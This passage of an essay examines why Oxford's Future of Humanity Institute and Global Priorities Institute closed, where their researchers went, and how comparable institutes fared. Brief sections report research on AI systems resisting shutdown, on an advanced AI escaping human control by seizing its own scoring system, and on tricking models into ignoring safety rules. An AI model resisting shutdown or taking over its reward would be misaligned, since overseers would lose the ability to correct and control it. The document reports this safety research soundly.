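Thornley and four co-authors then tested the training method on simple agents that moved around small grids collecting coins. An agent could press a button to delay its own shutdown, and it received a smaller reward each time it repeated a run of the same length. The best policy was therefore to collect coins efficiently in every run while varying the length at random. The agents learned to do this well, which shows that the reward scheme can work, but a small grid has very little in common with the settings where an AI system resisting shutdown would be a concern.

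This line of work benefited considerably from GPI's approach, because referees in decision theory could check the theorems and other philosophers could contribute without first accepting any forecast about superintelligence. But the referees at *Philosophical Studies* could vouch only for the argument. The evidence about training came from an experiment presented at a conference on AI safety, and two of Thornley's four papers on shutdown were still working papers when the institute closed. GPI allowed its researchers to go beyond philosophy journals when a problem required it.

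### Questions GPI would probably have missed

Thornley benefited from the work Armstrong and others had already done on the problem outside philosophy. In 2010, an institute like GPI might have struggled to justify a researcher's time on the question, because there was almost no academic literature to contribute to. But the mathematics was already available, so a bold decision theorist could have begun then.

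GPI's publication record fits this pattern. All the papers on AI risk in the philosophy section of its list are dated 2023 or later, when AI was already a major public subject, although some circulated earlier as drafts. In plans from April 2023, Vivalt still treated AI as an area where GPI was looking for a useful contribution. GPI economists had studied the effects of advanced AI on growth by early 2021, but economists already had suitable models for that question.

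Questions that belong to no single discipline are most at risk. FHI's roadmap for copying a brain into software combined neuroscience, microscopy and computing, so neither philosophy nor economics journals would have been an obvious place to publish it. Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive are similarly hard to place. Kulveit's epidemic forecasts would have fitted even less well, because they were valuable as a service that governments could use within days.

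GPI's work was broader than a strict journal rule would have allowed. Its researchers spent a significant part of their time looking for new topics, and in 2020–21 they ran a year-long trial of research on political institutions. In one resulting project, they questioned the common advice to support neglected causes. An extra campaigner usually achieves more where there are few others, but if a campaign needs a certain number of supporters to succeed, the most valuable recruit may be the one who joins when it almost has enough. GPI also planned a project on long-range forecasting, and MacAskill published a book for general readers, *What We Owe the Future*, while on its staff.

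In its plans for 2022, GPI worried about becoming too "ivory-tower", with research that favoured the concerns of mainstream academia over those of people making practical decisions about doing good. To avoid this, it planned more contact between its researchers and those people. This could help GPI choose more useful questions, but young researchers who wanted permanent academic jobs would still need papers in good journals.

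### The closure in July 2025

GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason on its website. Its directors, its funders and Oxford do not appear to have explained the closure publicly either. The cause is therefore unknown, although there is some evidence about the institute's condition in its last two years.

A shortage of money is an obvious possible reason for the closure. The most recent award to GPI on Open Philanthropy's list is from October 2023, and Open Philanthropy's four-year grant from June 2021 would have run out at about the time GPI closed. When a reader of the 2024 agendas asked whether GPI was short of funds, Vivalt conceded that money was less freely available than before and that this called for some different decisions. But she called the reader's picture misleading, writing that GPI had other funders and that grants could pay for activities many years ahead. The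 dates do not prove that GPI ran out of money, and it is unknown whether GPI asked Open Philanthropy for another grant.

The same reader noticed that GPI had not run its fellowship for doctoral students that year. Vivalt said this was because the fellowship took an enormous amount of researchers' time, and GPI could get most of the benefit by running it less often and choosing participants more carefully. The reader also had the impression that GPI had stopped hiring postdoctoral researchers. Vivalt did not address this, but she said she would not correct every inaccuracy, so her silence does not confirm it. If GPI had stopped hiring, whether for lack of money or another reason, it would have shrunk as its fixed-term contracts expired, just as FHI did.

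The evidence of a leadership problem is firmer. In the same reply, Vivalt announced that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Bales, who had joined as a postdoctoral researcher in 2021, would be acting director. GPI would therefore need a third permanent director within about three years. An institute without a permanent director is in a weak position to apply for several more years of funding. GPI may have been unable to find a successor, or it may have stopped looking because its future was already in doubt.

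The faculty could also have decided that it no longer wanted to host GPI. It had recently closed FHI, and some people in effective altruism saw the loss of GPI as the end of the movement's formal presence in the University after the FTX scandal. No known document supports this explanation. GPI's closing page does not complain about the faculty, whereas FHI's statement mentioned "administrative headwinds". This is only slight evidence against a similar conflict, since departing staff may have had good reasons to be polite. The scandal alone also does not explain the timing well, because GPI continued for more than two and a half years after FTX collapsed.

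GPI published its new agendas only eight months before it closed. Vivalt explained that they were mainly for researchers elsewhere, who could go on using them without GPI, so their publication does not show that the closure was unexpected. The most plausible explanation for the closure is that GPI lost its director when money was harder to raise and did not find a way to replace both the director and the funding. This fits what Vivalt said publicly, but it remains a guess. It would fit nearly as well if the faculty had decided to close GPI, or if GPI's own staff had decided that the institute had done its job.

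### GPI as the survivor

After FHI closed in 2024, the independent writer Gwern, commenting under *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, called GPI the closest thing to FHI still at Oxford and thought it had "navigated Oxford better". Ough also cited GPI as a comparable organisation that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy.

GPI's closure in 2025 does not refute the earlier observation that the institute was recruiting when FHI, under the same faculty, could not.

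GPI's closure may weaken a stronger conclusion that many readers would draw, that academic respectability can protect such an institute. If GPI closed because its funding ended, its papers may have satisfied the faculty but not persuaded donors to keep funding it. If the faculty withdrew its support, respectability was not enough to satisfy even the host. The closure would leave that conclusion largely intact only if GPI's own staff chose to stop.

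The comparison was also premature, because GPI was only six years old in April 2024. At the same age, in 2011, FHI was hiring its first technical AI safety researcher, and the freeze was still nine years away. GPI closed after seven and a half years, less than half of FHI's lifetime.

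## Where the people and the research went

Researchers were still working on most of FHI's and GPI's subjects in October 2026. AI governance research grew quickly after the team working on it left Oxford University. Work on population ethics and digital minds continues, but the researchers are scattered. Open-ended research across many fields, which FHI did for most of its existence, has no obvious institution to host it.

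| Person or team | Main topic | Where they or their work went | Is the same kind of question still alive there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI's AI governance team | How governments and companies should manage AI | Centre for the Governance of AI, London | Yes, with more staff and shorter deadlines |
| Nick Bostrom | Humanity's long-term prospects | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Yes, recently through work on digital minds |
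| Anders Sandberg | Rare disasters and the far future | Mimir Center, Stockholm | Yes |
| Toby Ord | Existential risk and ethics | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Partly, as he now writes mostly about AI |
| Owain Evans | Truthfulness of language models | Major AI developers use a test he helped to create | Yes, as part of testing models |
| Hilary Greaves | Longtermism and population ethics | Journals and academic books | Yes, among philosophers and economists |
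| Elliott Thornley | AI shutdown and population ethics | Journals, with some papers still in draft | Yes, among philosophers |
| Digital-minds researchers | Whether software could have experiences that matter morally | Several institutions, including Bostrom's | Yes |
| Forethought | Global priorities research | Independent organisation in Oxford | Partly, as it now concentrates on advanced AI |

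### AI governance after Oxford

The team that left FHI in 2021 became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. It relaunched as a nonprofit with a core team of ten and worked in the same building as FHI. In its announcement, GovAI thanked FHI and the University for "an excellent initial home" and said its new structure gave it more flexibility. Its founder, Allan Dafoe, had moved to the AI company DeepMind. Ben Garfinkel, the head of FHI's AI governance team, took over as acting director and still leads the organisation.

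GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), so it is now as large as FHI was at its peak. It spent $11.9 million that year, almost twice as much as in 2024, and moved from Oxford to London in April. About 18,000 people applied for its three-month fellowships. The report gives the number of fellows as 81 in one place and 74 in another.

Leaving Oxford doesn't explain all of this growth, because AI attracted much more money and attention after 2021. But GovAI could not have grown from ten people to 40 under the faculty's hiring freeze, however much money it had.

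GovAI's questions have changed too. Garfinkel writes that it began with the then-speculative premise that AI would transform the world, and that the main question now is what decision-makers can do about it. Some of its 2025 research addressed useful questions that were neither speculative nor long-term. Its researchers compared the cost of building a data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and studied how the US Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs.

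Some of GovAI's work is closer to FHI's. Luca Righetti estimated how much AI might increase the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. He assumed that AI helped an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and to plan an attack. In his model, the annual chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). Eleven specialists and forecasters reviewed the estimate and reached similar middle values, but were very uncertain.

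FHI's technical AI researchers were also in demand. Ough reports that many FHI alumni now work at leading AI companies, and that major developers still use Evans's truthfulness test. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI, and Eric Drexler still works on AI strategy.

### Population ethics and digital minds

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Suppose one world has 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each, and another has a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. The totals are 800 billion and 1,000 billion, so anyone who ranks worlds by total welfare must prefer the second, even though every life in it is barely worth living. Most people find this conclusion hard to accept.

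One solution is to subtract a threshold from each person's welfare. With a threshold of 5, the first world scores 750 billion and the second scores minus 4,000 billion. But then adding a person with a welfare of 3 makes the world worse, even though that person's life is worth living. Some philosophers and economists therefore replace the single threshold with a range, and treat adding a life within that range as neither better nor worse than not adding it.

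Thornley published a paper on views of this kind in 2025, and the economists Bossert, Cato and Kamaga contributed two more to GPI's working papers that year. Researchers can do such work alone, and journals in philosophy and economics already publish it, so the subject doesn't depend on any one institute. It is less clear whether the team has stayed together, because GPI's closing page lists many papers by Greaves, Thornley and their colleagues but no new positions for them.

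Digital minds are a less established topic. In 2006, Bostrom asked whether two identical brains in the same state would have two experiences or one. The answer would matter a great deal if a computer could run a million copies of a mind in pain. During the pandemic, FHI started a programme on digital minds led by Robert Long. In 2023, Patrick Butlin and others published a long study of AI consciousness. They identified the features a machine would need to be conscious under each of the main scientific theories, then looked for those features in existing systems.

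Butlin later worked at GPI, which produced about 15 papers on digital minds, so this research had already survived one institute's closure when the second closed. People still work on the subject. Bostrom's *Media resources and contact information* page describes the ethics of digital minds as a focus of some of his recent work. In 2025, Noemi Dreksler of GovAI, Caviola of GPI and five others published a study of whether AI researchers and the public believe that AI systems could have experiences. Researchers in different organisations can evidently still collaborate on the subject, but a young researcher who wants to specialise in it has fewer places to go.

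### Forethought and the missing successor to GPI

No successor to the Global Priorities Institute appears to have opened by October 2026. The institute left its research questions to "a community of interested researchers" and set up a mailing list for news of any future project that continues its mission.

The closest candidate for a successor to GPI was the Forethought Foundation, a charity that promoted global priorities research while GPI was open. It has since become a separate organisation, called Forethought, and turned to advanced AI. This is a reasonable change, because a group that studies the world's priorities and concludes that AI is the most urgent should probably work on it.

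But GPI studied which problems should come first, and an organisation that has settled on an answer has less reason to keep checking it. If someone discovered a cheap way to prevent most pandemics, researchers hired for their knowledge of AI would be badly placed to judge whether the discovery should change their priorities, and would find it awkward to conclude that it should.

Forethought still does some work on other subjects. Ord is a research affiliate there, and Forethought's *Toby Ord* page lists five of his essays from 2025, four about AI and one about how to compare infinite quantities. In one of the AI essays, he suggests that an AI agent may have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. FHI used the same arithmetic to estimate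 the risk of natural extinction, so Ord is applying some of his old methods to a new subject.

Ord is still at Oxford. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, *Dr Toby Ord*, describes his subject as "the big picture questions facing humanity" and lists him as a member of GovAI's board. In July 2026 he recorded an interview with Robert Wiblin about 14 mistakes people make when predicting the arrival of human-level AI, a big subject but narrower than the range he could cover at FHI.

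### Research without a fixed subject

Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, which is the nearest match to FHI in breadth. The centre is a project of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Its planned topics, according to the institute, include the management of outer space, social collapse, relations between humans and animals, and emulated minds. On his institute page, Sandberg describes his focus as the very long-term future and unlikely, high-impact disasters.

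Work on at least one topic, the "time of perils" hypothesis, has moved from Oxford to Stockholm. The hypothesis is that the risk of human extinction is unusually high now but will fall if humanity survives the present era. GPI studied it in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), a working paper from the Mimir Center in Stockholm, also discusses it.

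The hypothesis matters because it changes the value of preventing extinction. If the risk is 10 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to survive nine centuries on average (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Halving the risk in this century alone raises the average to 9.5 centuries, a gain of fifty years. But if the risk falls to 0.01 per cent per century after this one, the same halving raises the average from 9,000 centuries to 9,500, a gain of 50,000 years.

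The Mimir Center chose its main topics in advance, whereas Bostrom described FHI's agenda in 2006 as "opportunistic". FHI also had to promise its funders particular projects, so this difference is easy to exaggerate. Recruitment may be the more important difference, as there is no sign that the Mimir Center takes on young generalists on the scale of FHI's Research Scholars Programme.

Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative and is its director of research. He too can presumably work on whatever he likes, and he is writing a book on an undisclosed topic. FHI also gave junior researchers this freedom, but little is publicly known about who else works at the initiative.

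### Had FHI served its purpose?

Shortly before the closure, Bostrom wrote on his website that work like FHI's now had much broader support and that the institute had basically served its purpose. According to FHI's closing statement, researchers in AI companies, governments, charities and universities now work on topics that once barely survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department".

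Ord told the farewell gathering that FHI's offspring were alive and well. According to Ough, he added that perhaps nothing would replace the particular kind of organisation FHI was, and that perhaps this was okay. People disagree mainly about how much any such loss matters.

There is good evidence for this view, even though people have obvious reasons to be consoling at a farewell. GovAI alone has as many staff as FHI had at its peak. Sandberg also warns that old organisations can lose their mission and keep consuming resources that would do more good elsewhere, and he thinks FHI ended before this happened. But he believes FHI could have achieved far more, and he admits that many of its successors "are not FHI-like or have different goals".

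It also depends on what FHI's purpose was. If the purpose was to get AI safety and existential risk taken seriously, FHI had largely succeeded by 2024. But on its first website, in 2005, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". That work can't be finished, because new technologies keep changing the prospects.

The other view is that FHI was most valuable as a shared setting where people came across questions they had not planned to study. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician and friend of Sandberg's, called FHI a "uniquely powerful and creative research environment" in a blog post that week, though he had visited only twice. He hoped its ideas would continue at four other organisations, including GPI, which closed fifteen months later.

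A good example is the 2018 paper "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord. The paradox is that the galaxy seems likely to contain many civilisations, yet we see no sign of them. Suppose there is an even chance that it contains 1,000 others or none. The average is 500, which makes the silence look strange, but there is still a 50 per cent chance that we are alone. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" showed that realistic uncertainty about the origins of life likewise leaves a substantial chance that we are alone, even when the average is high. A neuroscientist, an engineer and a philosopher wrote the paper, and no grant for AI governance would obviously have paid for it.

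FHI's research on jobs also took an unexpected turn when, as Sandberg recalls, a broad programme on future technology that began in 2011 led Carl Frey and Michael Osborne to a new way of estimating which jobs machines could do. This produced the famous and often misunderstood claim that automation might put 47 per cent of jobs at risk. Other Oxford programmes took over that work, and Osborne now co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The example shows that an open-ended programme can produce valuable research that continues elsewhere.

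These examples don't prove that the setting was essential, because the same people might have met at conferences or online. Drafts and emails showing how particular ideas began would be stronger evidence, as would a comparison of the researchers' work before and after they separated. Sandberg quotes an FHI member who thought the institute depended on rare people and an intellectual culture, and that the culture had already spread to other groups. If so, the closure did less damage than it appears to have done.

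Those who think FHI had finished its job would have to show that researchers elsewhere still find important neglected questions about as often as FHI did. GovAI's success is not enough to show this, because FHI had already chosen AI governance as a subject by 2017. One could list the best new questions about humanity's future since 2020 and find out who first worked on each and who paid them. The list should start in 2020 rather than 2024 because the freeze had emptied much of the institute long before it closed.

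Even a clear decline in new questions would be hard to interpret, because AI has become so urgent that many of these researchers might have concentrated on it anyway. Bostrom now favours shorter projects because he thinks little time is left before AI reaches human level, and FHI might have narrowed its work for the same reason if it had stayed open.

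## Comparable institutes that lasted, and others that closed

FHI and GPI shared a university, a faculty and some funders, so comparing them with each other can't separate the effect of Oxford from the effect of their subject. Comparing them with other institutes can help. If researchers at another university have studied human extinction for years without a similar dispute, the subject alone probably didn't cause FHI's closure. If institutes unrelated to longtermism also close, some of the reasons FHI and GPI closed may be ordinary.

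The table compares five institutes that have lasted with two that have not, and includes FHI for reference.

| Institute | Host or employer | Main funding | Administration | How others judge the work | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | Faculty of Philosophy | Grants and gifts, mostly from one foundation in later years | The faculty and FHI's own administrators | FHI and the faculty had different standards | Closed in 2024 |
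| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | Institute for Technology and Humanity | Several grants and gifts | The host institute and the school above it | Research, teaching and influence on policy | Open and hiring |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Institute for Technology and Humanity | £10 million over ten years from 2016 | Probably the same as above | Research and teaching | Founding grant due to end |
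| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Oxford Martin School | Unclear | Oxford Martin School | Research and its use by governments | Open |
| Uehiro Oxford Institute | Humanities Division | A foundation's gift, size not public | Its own staff within the division | Philosophical research, teaching and outside advice | Open, seeking a director |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | University departments, mainly computer science | $5.6 million over five years, then $12 million over five more | Its own staff, with help from a charity | Peer review, often at AI conferences | Open |
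| Institute of Advanced Studies, University College London | The university | Unclear | A small permanent staff | Exchange between disciplines, which is hard to measure | Due to close in July |
| The New Institute, Hamburg | A private foundation | One founder | Its own directors | The founder's view of its benefit to society | Said farewell in February |

### Cambridge's two centres

The institute closest to FHI in subject is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to its *About us* page, the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set out in 2012 to direct a small part of Cambridge's talent toward humanity's long-term survival. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, and it grew to a full-time team of fourteen.

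A team of that size on two- or three-year contracts needs five to seven appointments or renewals a year, compared with 13 to 20 at FHI's peak. CSER may have grown since that count, but its hosts have probably had much less work than Oxford's philosophers did. This fits the view that FHI outgrew its faculty.

CSER also has a more suitable host. It is part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, launched in 2023, which brings the humanities and social sciences together with medicine, natural science and technology. The University of Cambridge's advertisement *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*, for a job starting in 2026, invited candidates from fields such as disaster management, international security and emerging technology. Such candidates should seem less unusual at an institute that already covers many disciplines. By Sandberg's account, FHI struggled to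 make senior appointments of this kind at Oxford.

Cambridge hasn't solved the problem of short-term money, since it initially had funds for only three years of this post. But the assistant professor would also teach and examine students on a new master's degree in global risk. A degree brings in fees, and a university that has admitted students can't easily let all their teachers' contracts run out. FHI's researchers had no teaching duties, which gave them more time for research but also meant that no Oxford course depended on them.

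The survival of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) weakens the explanation that the FTX scandal closed FHI, because CSER has some of the same donors. Three days after FHI closed, CSER announced that Open Philanthropy had awarded one of its researchers money for work on testing AI agents. Cambridge also openly appeals for public donations to CSER on the university's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page, whereas Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped FHI from raising money. CSER's survival doesn't show whether Bostrom's 1996 email contributed to FHI's closure, because the email was a problem only for FHI.

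Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had for a time repaired FHI's relations with its faculty, later helped to run both Cambridge centres. Their survival is consistent with his view that people with unusual ideas can get on with a university if they take its procedures seriously. But the centres were also at a different university and, at least in CSER's case, had fewer staff, so it is impossible to tell how much his approach contributed.

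The other centre is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which CSER launched in 2016 with a ten-year grant of £10 million. It is now part of the same institute as CSER. The grant was long enough to cover three consecutive three-year contracts, so the centre could renew staff contracts without first finding a new donor. Its survival so far is therefore weak evidence of how it will manage without the grant, which was due to run out in about 2026. It is unclear what has replaced the money. GPI closed at about the time its four-year grant from 2021 would have ended, and the Leverhulme Centre is only now reaching the same point.

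### Other hosts at Oxford

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is part of the Oxford Martin School, which provided FHI's first funding. According to its *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024), the initiative's researchers published nine reports that year and held eight online workshops for officials, companies and academics. One affiliate went on secondment to the European AI Office, another joined Britain's AI Safety Institute, and a postdoctoral researcher became a vice-chair of the group drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

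The initiative had already advised students in engineering and computer science, and it expected to fund seven doctoral students a year from autumn 2025. If each doctorate takes three or four years, it will have 21 to 28 students at once, more than half as many people as FHI had at its peak. Doctoral students are not employees, so the School can build a large group without hiring each member. FHI's Research Scholars Programme also trained young researchers, but it could not admit any during the hiring freeze.

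So Oxford as a whole was willing to host outward-looking work on advanced AI, which counts against any explanation based on University-wide hostility. It is much less clear that the School would have wanted FHI in its later years, because the School favoured research that was useful for policy. Research on AI regulation meets that test more easily than research on alien civilisations.

The Uehiro Oxford Institute is a better comparison because it began in the same faculty as FHI. Its predecessor, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, opened in 2003. Sandberg writes that FHI "incubated inside and alongside" it. The two shared offices in Littlegate House for years and stayed close until FHI moved in 2021.

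The new institute replaced the old centre on 1 October 2024, less than six months after FHI closed. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024) credits a "transformative gift" from the Uehiro Foundation, a Japanese charity that had supported the centre from the beginning. The institute is part of the Humanities Division, which is one level above the Faculty of Philosophy. Oxford was therefore prepared to let an interdisciplinary group leave the faculty, keep its links with philosophers and spend a donor's money on new posts. FHI had looked for a new host in the colleges and the physics faculty, but it isn't known whether it asked the division.

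This makes the reason Bostrom says the University gave him, a lack of "operational bandwidth", less convincing as a claim about Oxford in general, though it could still be true of FHI. The Uehiro gift may have paid for administrators, and a group that had worked with the faculty for two decades probably caused fewer surprises.

The new institute also has stronger roots in the University than FHI had. According to the University of Oxford's *Opportunity*, a notice seeking a new director in 2026, it helps to run a part-time master's degree in practical ethics that is among Oxford's most successful programmes. The director's post is permanent, although the research posts are still fixed-term. Roger Crisp, the founding director, was already an Oxford philosophy professor. These facts fit the explanation based on FHI's management about as well as the one based on different standards of good work,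 because Uehiro's philosophers got on better with the faculty and also did more conventional research.

The Faculty of Philosophy still hosts research on AI. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vacancies* page places that institute "under the aegis" of the faculty, and in August 2026 the institute was recruiting two communications officers. The faculty had also advertised a three-year fellowship in AI and theoretical philosophy, to begin in October 2025. It is therefore unlikely that the faculty objected to AI, outside money or short contracts.

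Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (June 2019) reported that Stephen Schwarzman, a co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, was paying for a new humanities building that would house the institute. The faculty was therefore probably preparing for its own AI institute when it froze FHI's hiring the next year. That may have made its administrators busier or made FHI seem less necessary, but there is no direct evidence that either influenced the freeze.

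### A computer science department at Berkeley

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, started the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. The main founding grant was $5.56 million over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016). Russell also had about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, and smaller sums from the Future of Life Institute and the US military's research agency. He estimated that the center could eventually spend $7 million a year.

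Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a $11.96 million renewal for another five years. This grant was roughly twice the first, and together they let CHAI plan for about a decade in two stages. FHI's funding had grown much more abruptly.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) differs from FHI most in who has a secure job. Its *Our People* page lists professors at Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton, all of whom hold posts in ordinary departments. If CHAI lost its grants, its postdoctoral researchers would have to leave, but Russell would still be a professor of computer science and could still supervise students. A department could not end the center's research simply by letting contracts expire, as Oxford's philosophy faculty did with FHI.

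CHAI avoids some of its university's bureaucracy with help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an independent charity. BERI employs Russell's executive assistant, for example. When Open Philanthropy funded this arrangement, it explained that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. It later described BERI's services to university groups as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Some of the administrative problems FHI complained about at Oxford therefore also affected groups at other universities.

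But outside help isn't enough to save an institute. *Mission* (2021), from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), lists FHI, CSER and CHAI as partners. BERI could buy equipment or employ an assistant for FHI, but it could not approve a University post.

CHAI also shows that some criticisms of FHI's management were about minor faults. Brundage complained that FHI's website was outdated, but CHAI's staff page still says that a psychologist will move to Princeton in July 2018.

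### What the survivors now study

CHAI has the best claim to still be working on long-horizon questions. Its researchers want to build AI systems that people can prove to be beneficial. One of their main tools is the assistance game, a mathematical model of a machine that must serve a person without knowing exactly what that person wants.

Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 units to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of costing her 10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2. If it first lets her stop it, and she knows what she wants, she will block the action only if it is harmful, and the expected value rises to 6. Uncertainty therefore gives the machine a reason to accept being switched off. That reason disappears if the machine becomes certain that its own judgement is right, and weakens if the owner often makes mistakes. Armstrong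 at FHI and Thornley at GPI studied the same problem using other approaches.

Michael Cohen, a research fellow at CHAI, works on an equally speculative question. He has identified conditions under which an advanced AI that plans far ahead would escape human control to control its own inputs. An AI pursuing a high score, for instance, might take over the scoring system as the surest way to get one.

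CHAI also does much work that other computer scientists can test immediately. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counted 32 papers by the center's students in the year to April 2023. In the best-known project of that year, researchers beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that would not fool a human player. The result supports a speculative worry that very capable systems can fail in ways nobody expects, but a referee only has to check the games, so the difference in standards that divided FHI from its faculty hardly arises.

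CHAI's subject, like GovAI's, has become more practical, and CHAI has not had to change it much. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop in June. Poster topics included provably beneficial AI and models of rational agents, as well as safeguards for language models, governance and the effects of AI on society.

CSER still describes its subject as human extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and in May 2024 its website carried an item on the future of "deep future" research. Most of its more recent work is closer to present dangers and policy. One of its researchers has a grant to study outbreaks of infectious disease in disrupted societies and ecosystems. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge announced that it was helping to launch an open course on nuclear weapons, and CSER's new director, S.M. Amadae, warned of a new arms race.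 The centre also advertised a job on a publicly funded programme that will connect civil servants with researchers, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026).

Job advertisements and news items suggest that CSER has moved towards policy, though they are a better guide to what a centre can get money for than to what its established researchers think about. Nuclear war and epidemics are existential risks in FHI's sense only if they are extreme enough, but both have large academic literatures, so a university can find people to judge research on them.

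The Oxford Martin initiative concentrates on policy. *Governing Through the Cloud*, one of its papers, proposes that companies that rent out computing power should help to regulate AI, much as banks help to police money laundering. A company that rents thousands of chips to a customer may be able to tell that they are being used to train a very large model, even if the customer tells no one. In November 2025 the initiative publicised a study which found that better reasoning can make AI models easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules. Governments can use such findings soon, and it may be clear within a few years whether the advice was good.

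According to its *About Us* page, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's researchers want to know what present people owe to future generations and how to prevent wars. The institute has recently advertised research posts on two narrower subjects, the ethics of reducing imprisonment and the future of insurance (*Research Fellow in the Ethics of Predictive Technologies*, 2025). Insurance is a normal subject for a centre of practical ethics, but FHI's insurance project was a distraction that came with its funding.

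### Closures in London and Hamburg

University College London (UCL) announced on 23 February 2026 that it would close its Institute of Advanced Studies at the end of July. The institute had opened in 2015 and hosted several dozen research fellows, as well as centres for the study of genocide, gender and racism. UCL said the institute "in its current form is not sustainable", according to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026). The article reported no scandal or feud with a faculty.

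This makes it more plausible that a shortage of money led to GPI's closure exactly a year earlier. A British university can evidently close a respectable humanities institute for financial reasons, even if nobody dislikes its research. The comparison fits FHI poorly, because FHI had millions of pounds it could not spend.

The staff of UCL's institute described it as a "utopian island" whose benefits were often immeasurable, in "a sea of hard facts and numbers". The problem is real, though the staff had an obvious interest in raising it. A conversation between a historian and a lawyer may lead to a good book ten years later, and nobody will record the conversation as the cause. FHI's supporters make the same argument about its seminars and whiteboards. The difficulty isn't peculiar to research on the far future, since UCL's institute had a conventional subject and also found it hard to show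 what such meetings were worth.

The closure of the New Institute in Hamburg can't be blamed on a university. Erck Rickmers, a shipping entrepreneur, set up its foundation in 2016 to let scholars in the humanities and social sciences work together "free from their academic obligations". Bostrom had a similar aim of protecting researchers from distractions. Rickmers first paid for four research centres at universities in California, Cambridge, Berlin and Venice. From 2021 he ran his own institute, where about 35 fellows at a time could live and work.

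Rickmers wrote in The New Institute's *Academic Year 2024/2025 Final Report* in February 2026 that the benefit to society had not been in reasonable proportion to the resources. He accepted full responsibility for conceptual and personal mistakes, but complained that for many scholars "considerations of personal career advancement seem to outweigh commitment to a shared purpose". He had also found it difficult to organise teamwork across disciplines.

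His complaint weakens the idea that FHI would have been safe outside the faculty. The Hamburg institute had its own building and managers and could appoint people without a dean's permission. But its fellows typically stayed for an academic year or less, and most were academics who would need a university's approval again afterwards. A historian with ten months in Hamburg has good reason to finish an article that will help her get a job, even if she believes strongly in the shared project. FHI offered two or three years, and some of its researchers could move on to AI companies or charities, where journal papers mattered less.

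Others besides Rickmers have assessed the institute. One group of fellows had studied and promoted a scheme for family-based businesses, and the institute's directors reported that Nigeria's government had adopted it as a national strategy against poverty. The scheme came from a Nigerian state government, though, so the fellows can claim only part of the credit. Pollock (2026), a commentator who had followed the institute since about 2020, quotes a former fellow, Minna Salami, on conflicts between "differing visions, egos, and expectations". He also objects that ten years is too short to know the project's effects.

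That objection is stronger for the residential institute, because it announced the end of its fellowships in August 2024, only about three years after the first fellows arrived. A donor judging FHI after three years, in 2008, would have seen plenty of papers, but Bostrom had not yet begun the book that became *Superintelligence*.

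## Whether a university can host such research: the argument tested

Former FHI staff made several separate complaints about Oxford. Together they suggest a general argument that universities are the wrong place for this kind of research:

1. Long-horizon speculative research yields little for years that an academic discipline recognises.
2. University units allot posts and administrative effort according to teaching and to what disciplines recognise.
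3. An institute that does badly by this measure lasts only while it is cheap to host or has a powerful patron.
4. Success makes such an institute larger, more visible and more expensive to host.

Therefore, universities sooner or later close institutes of this kind.

The argument fits FHI's history closely, but that history suggested it in the first place. A fair test has to include other institutes.

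### Recognition by a discipline

FHI's early output is weaker evidence against the first premise than it seems. Four researchers reported 40 journal papers in less than two years, but much of FHI's work in those years was on human enhancement, which already had journals and a European grant. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Its early papers show only that speculative researchers can do recognised work alongside their speculative work.

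GPI is a better counterexample. Its closing page lists nine papers that its staff published between 2020 and 2025 in *Ethics*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Noûs*, three of the most selective journals in philosophy. Some addressed questions as strange as any FHI studied, such as how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. The first premise is therefore false for some speculative questions, but it remains plausible for those that belong to no single discipline, which GPI tended to overlook.

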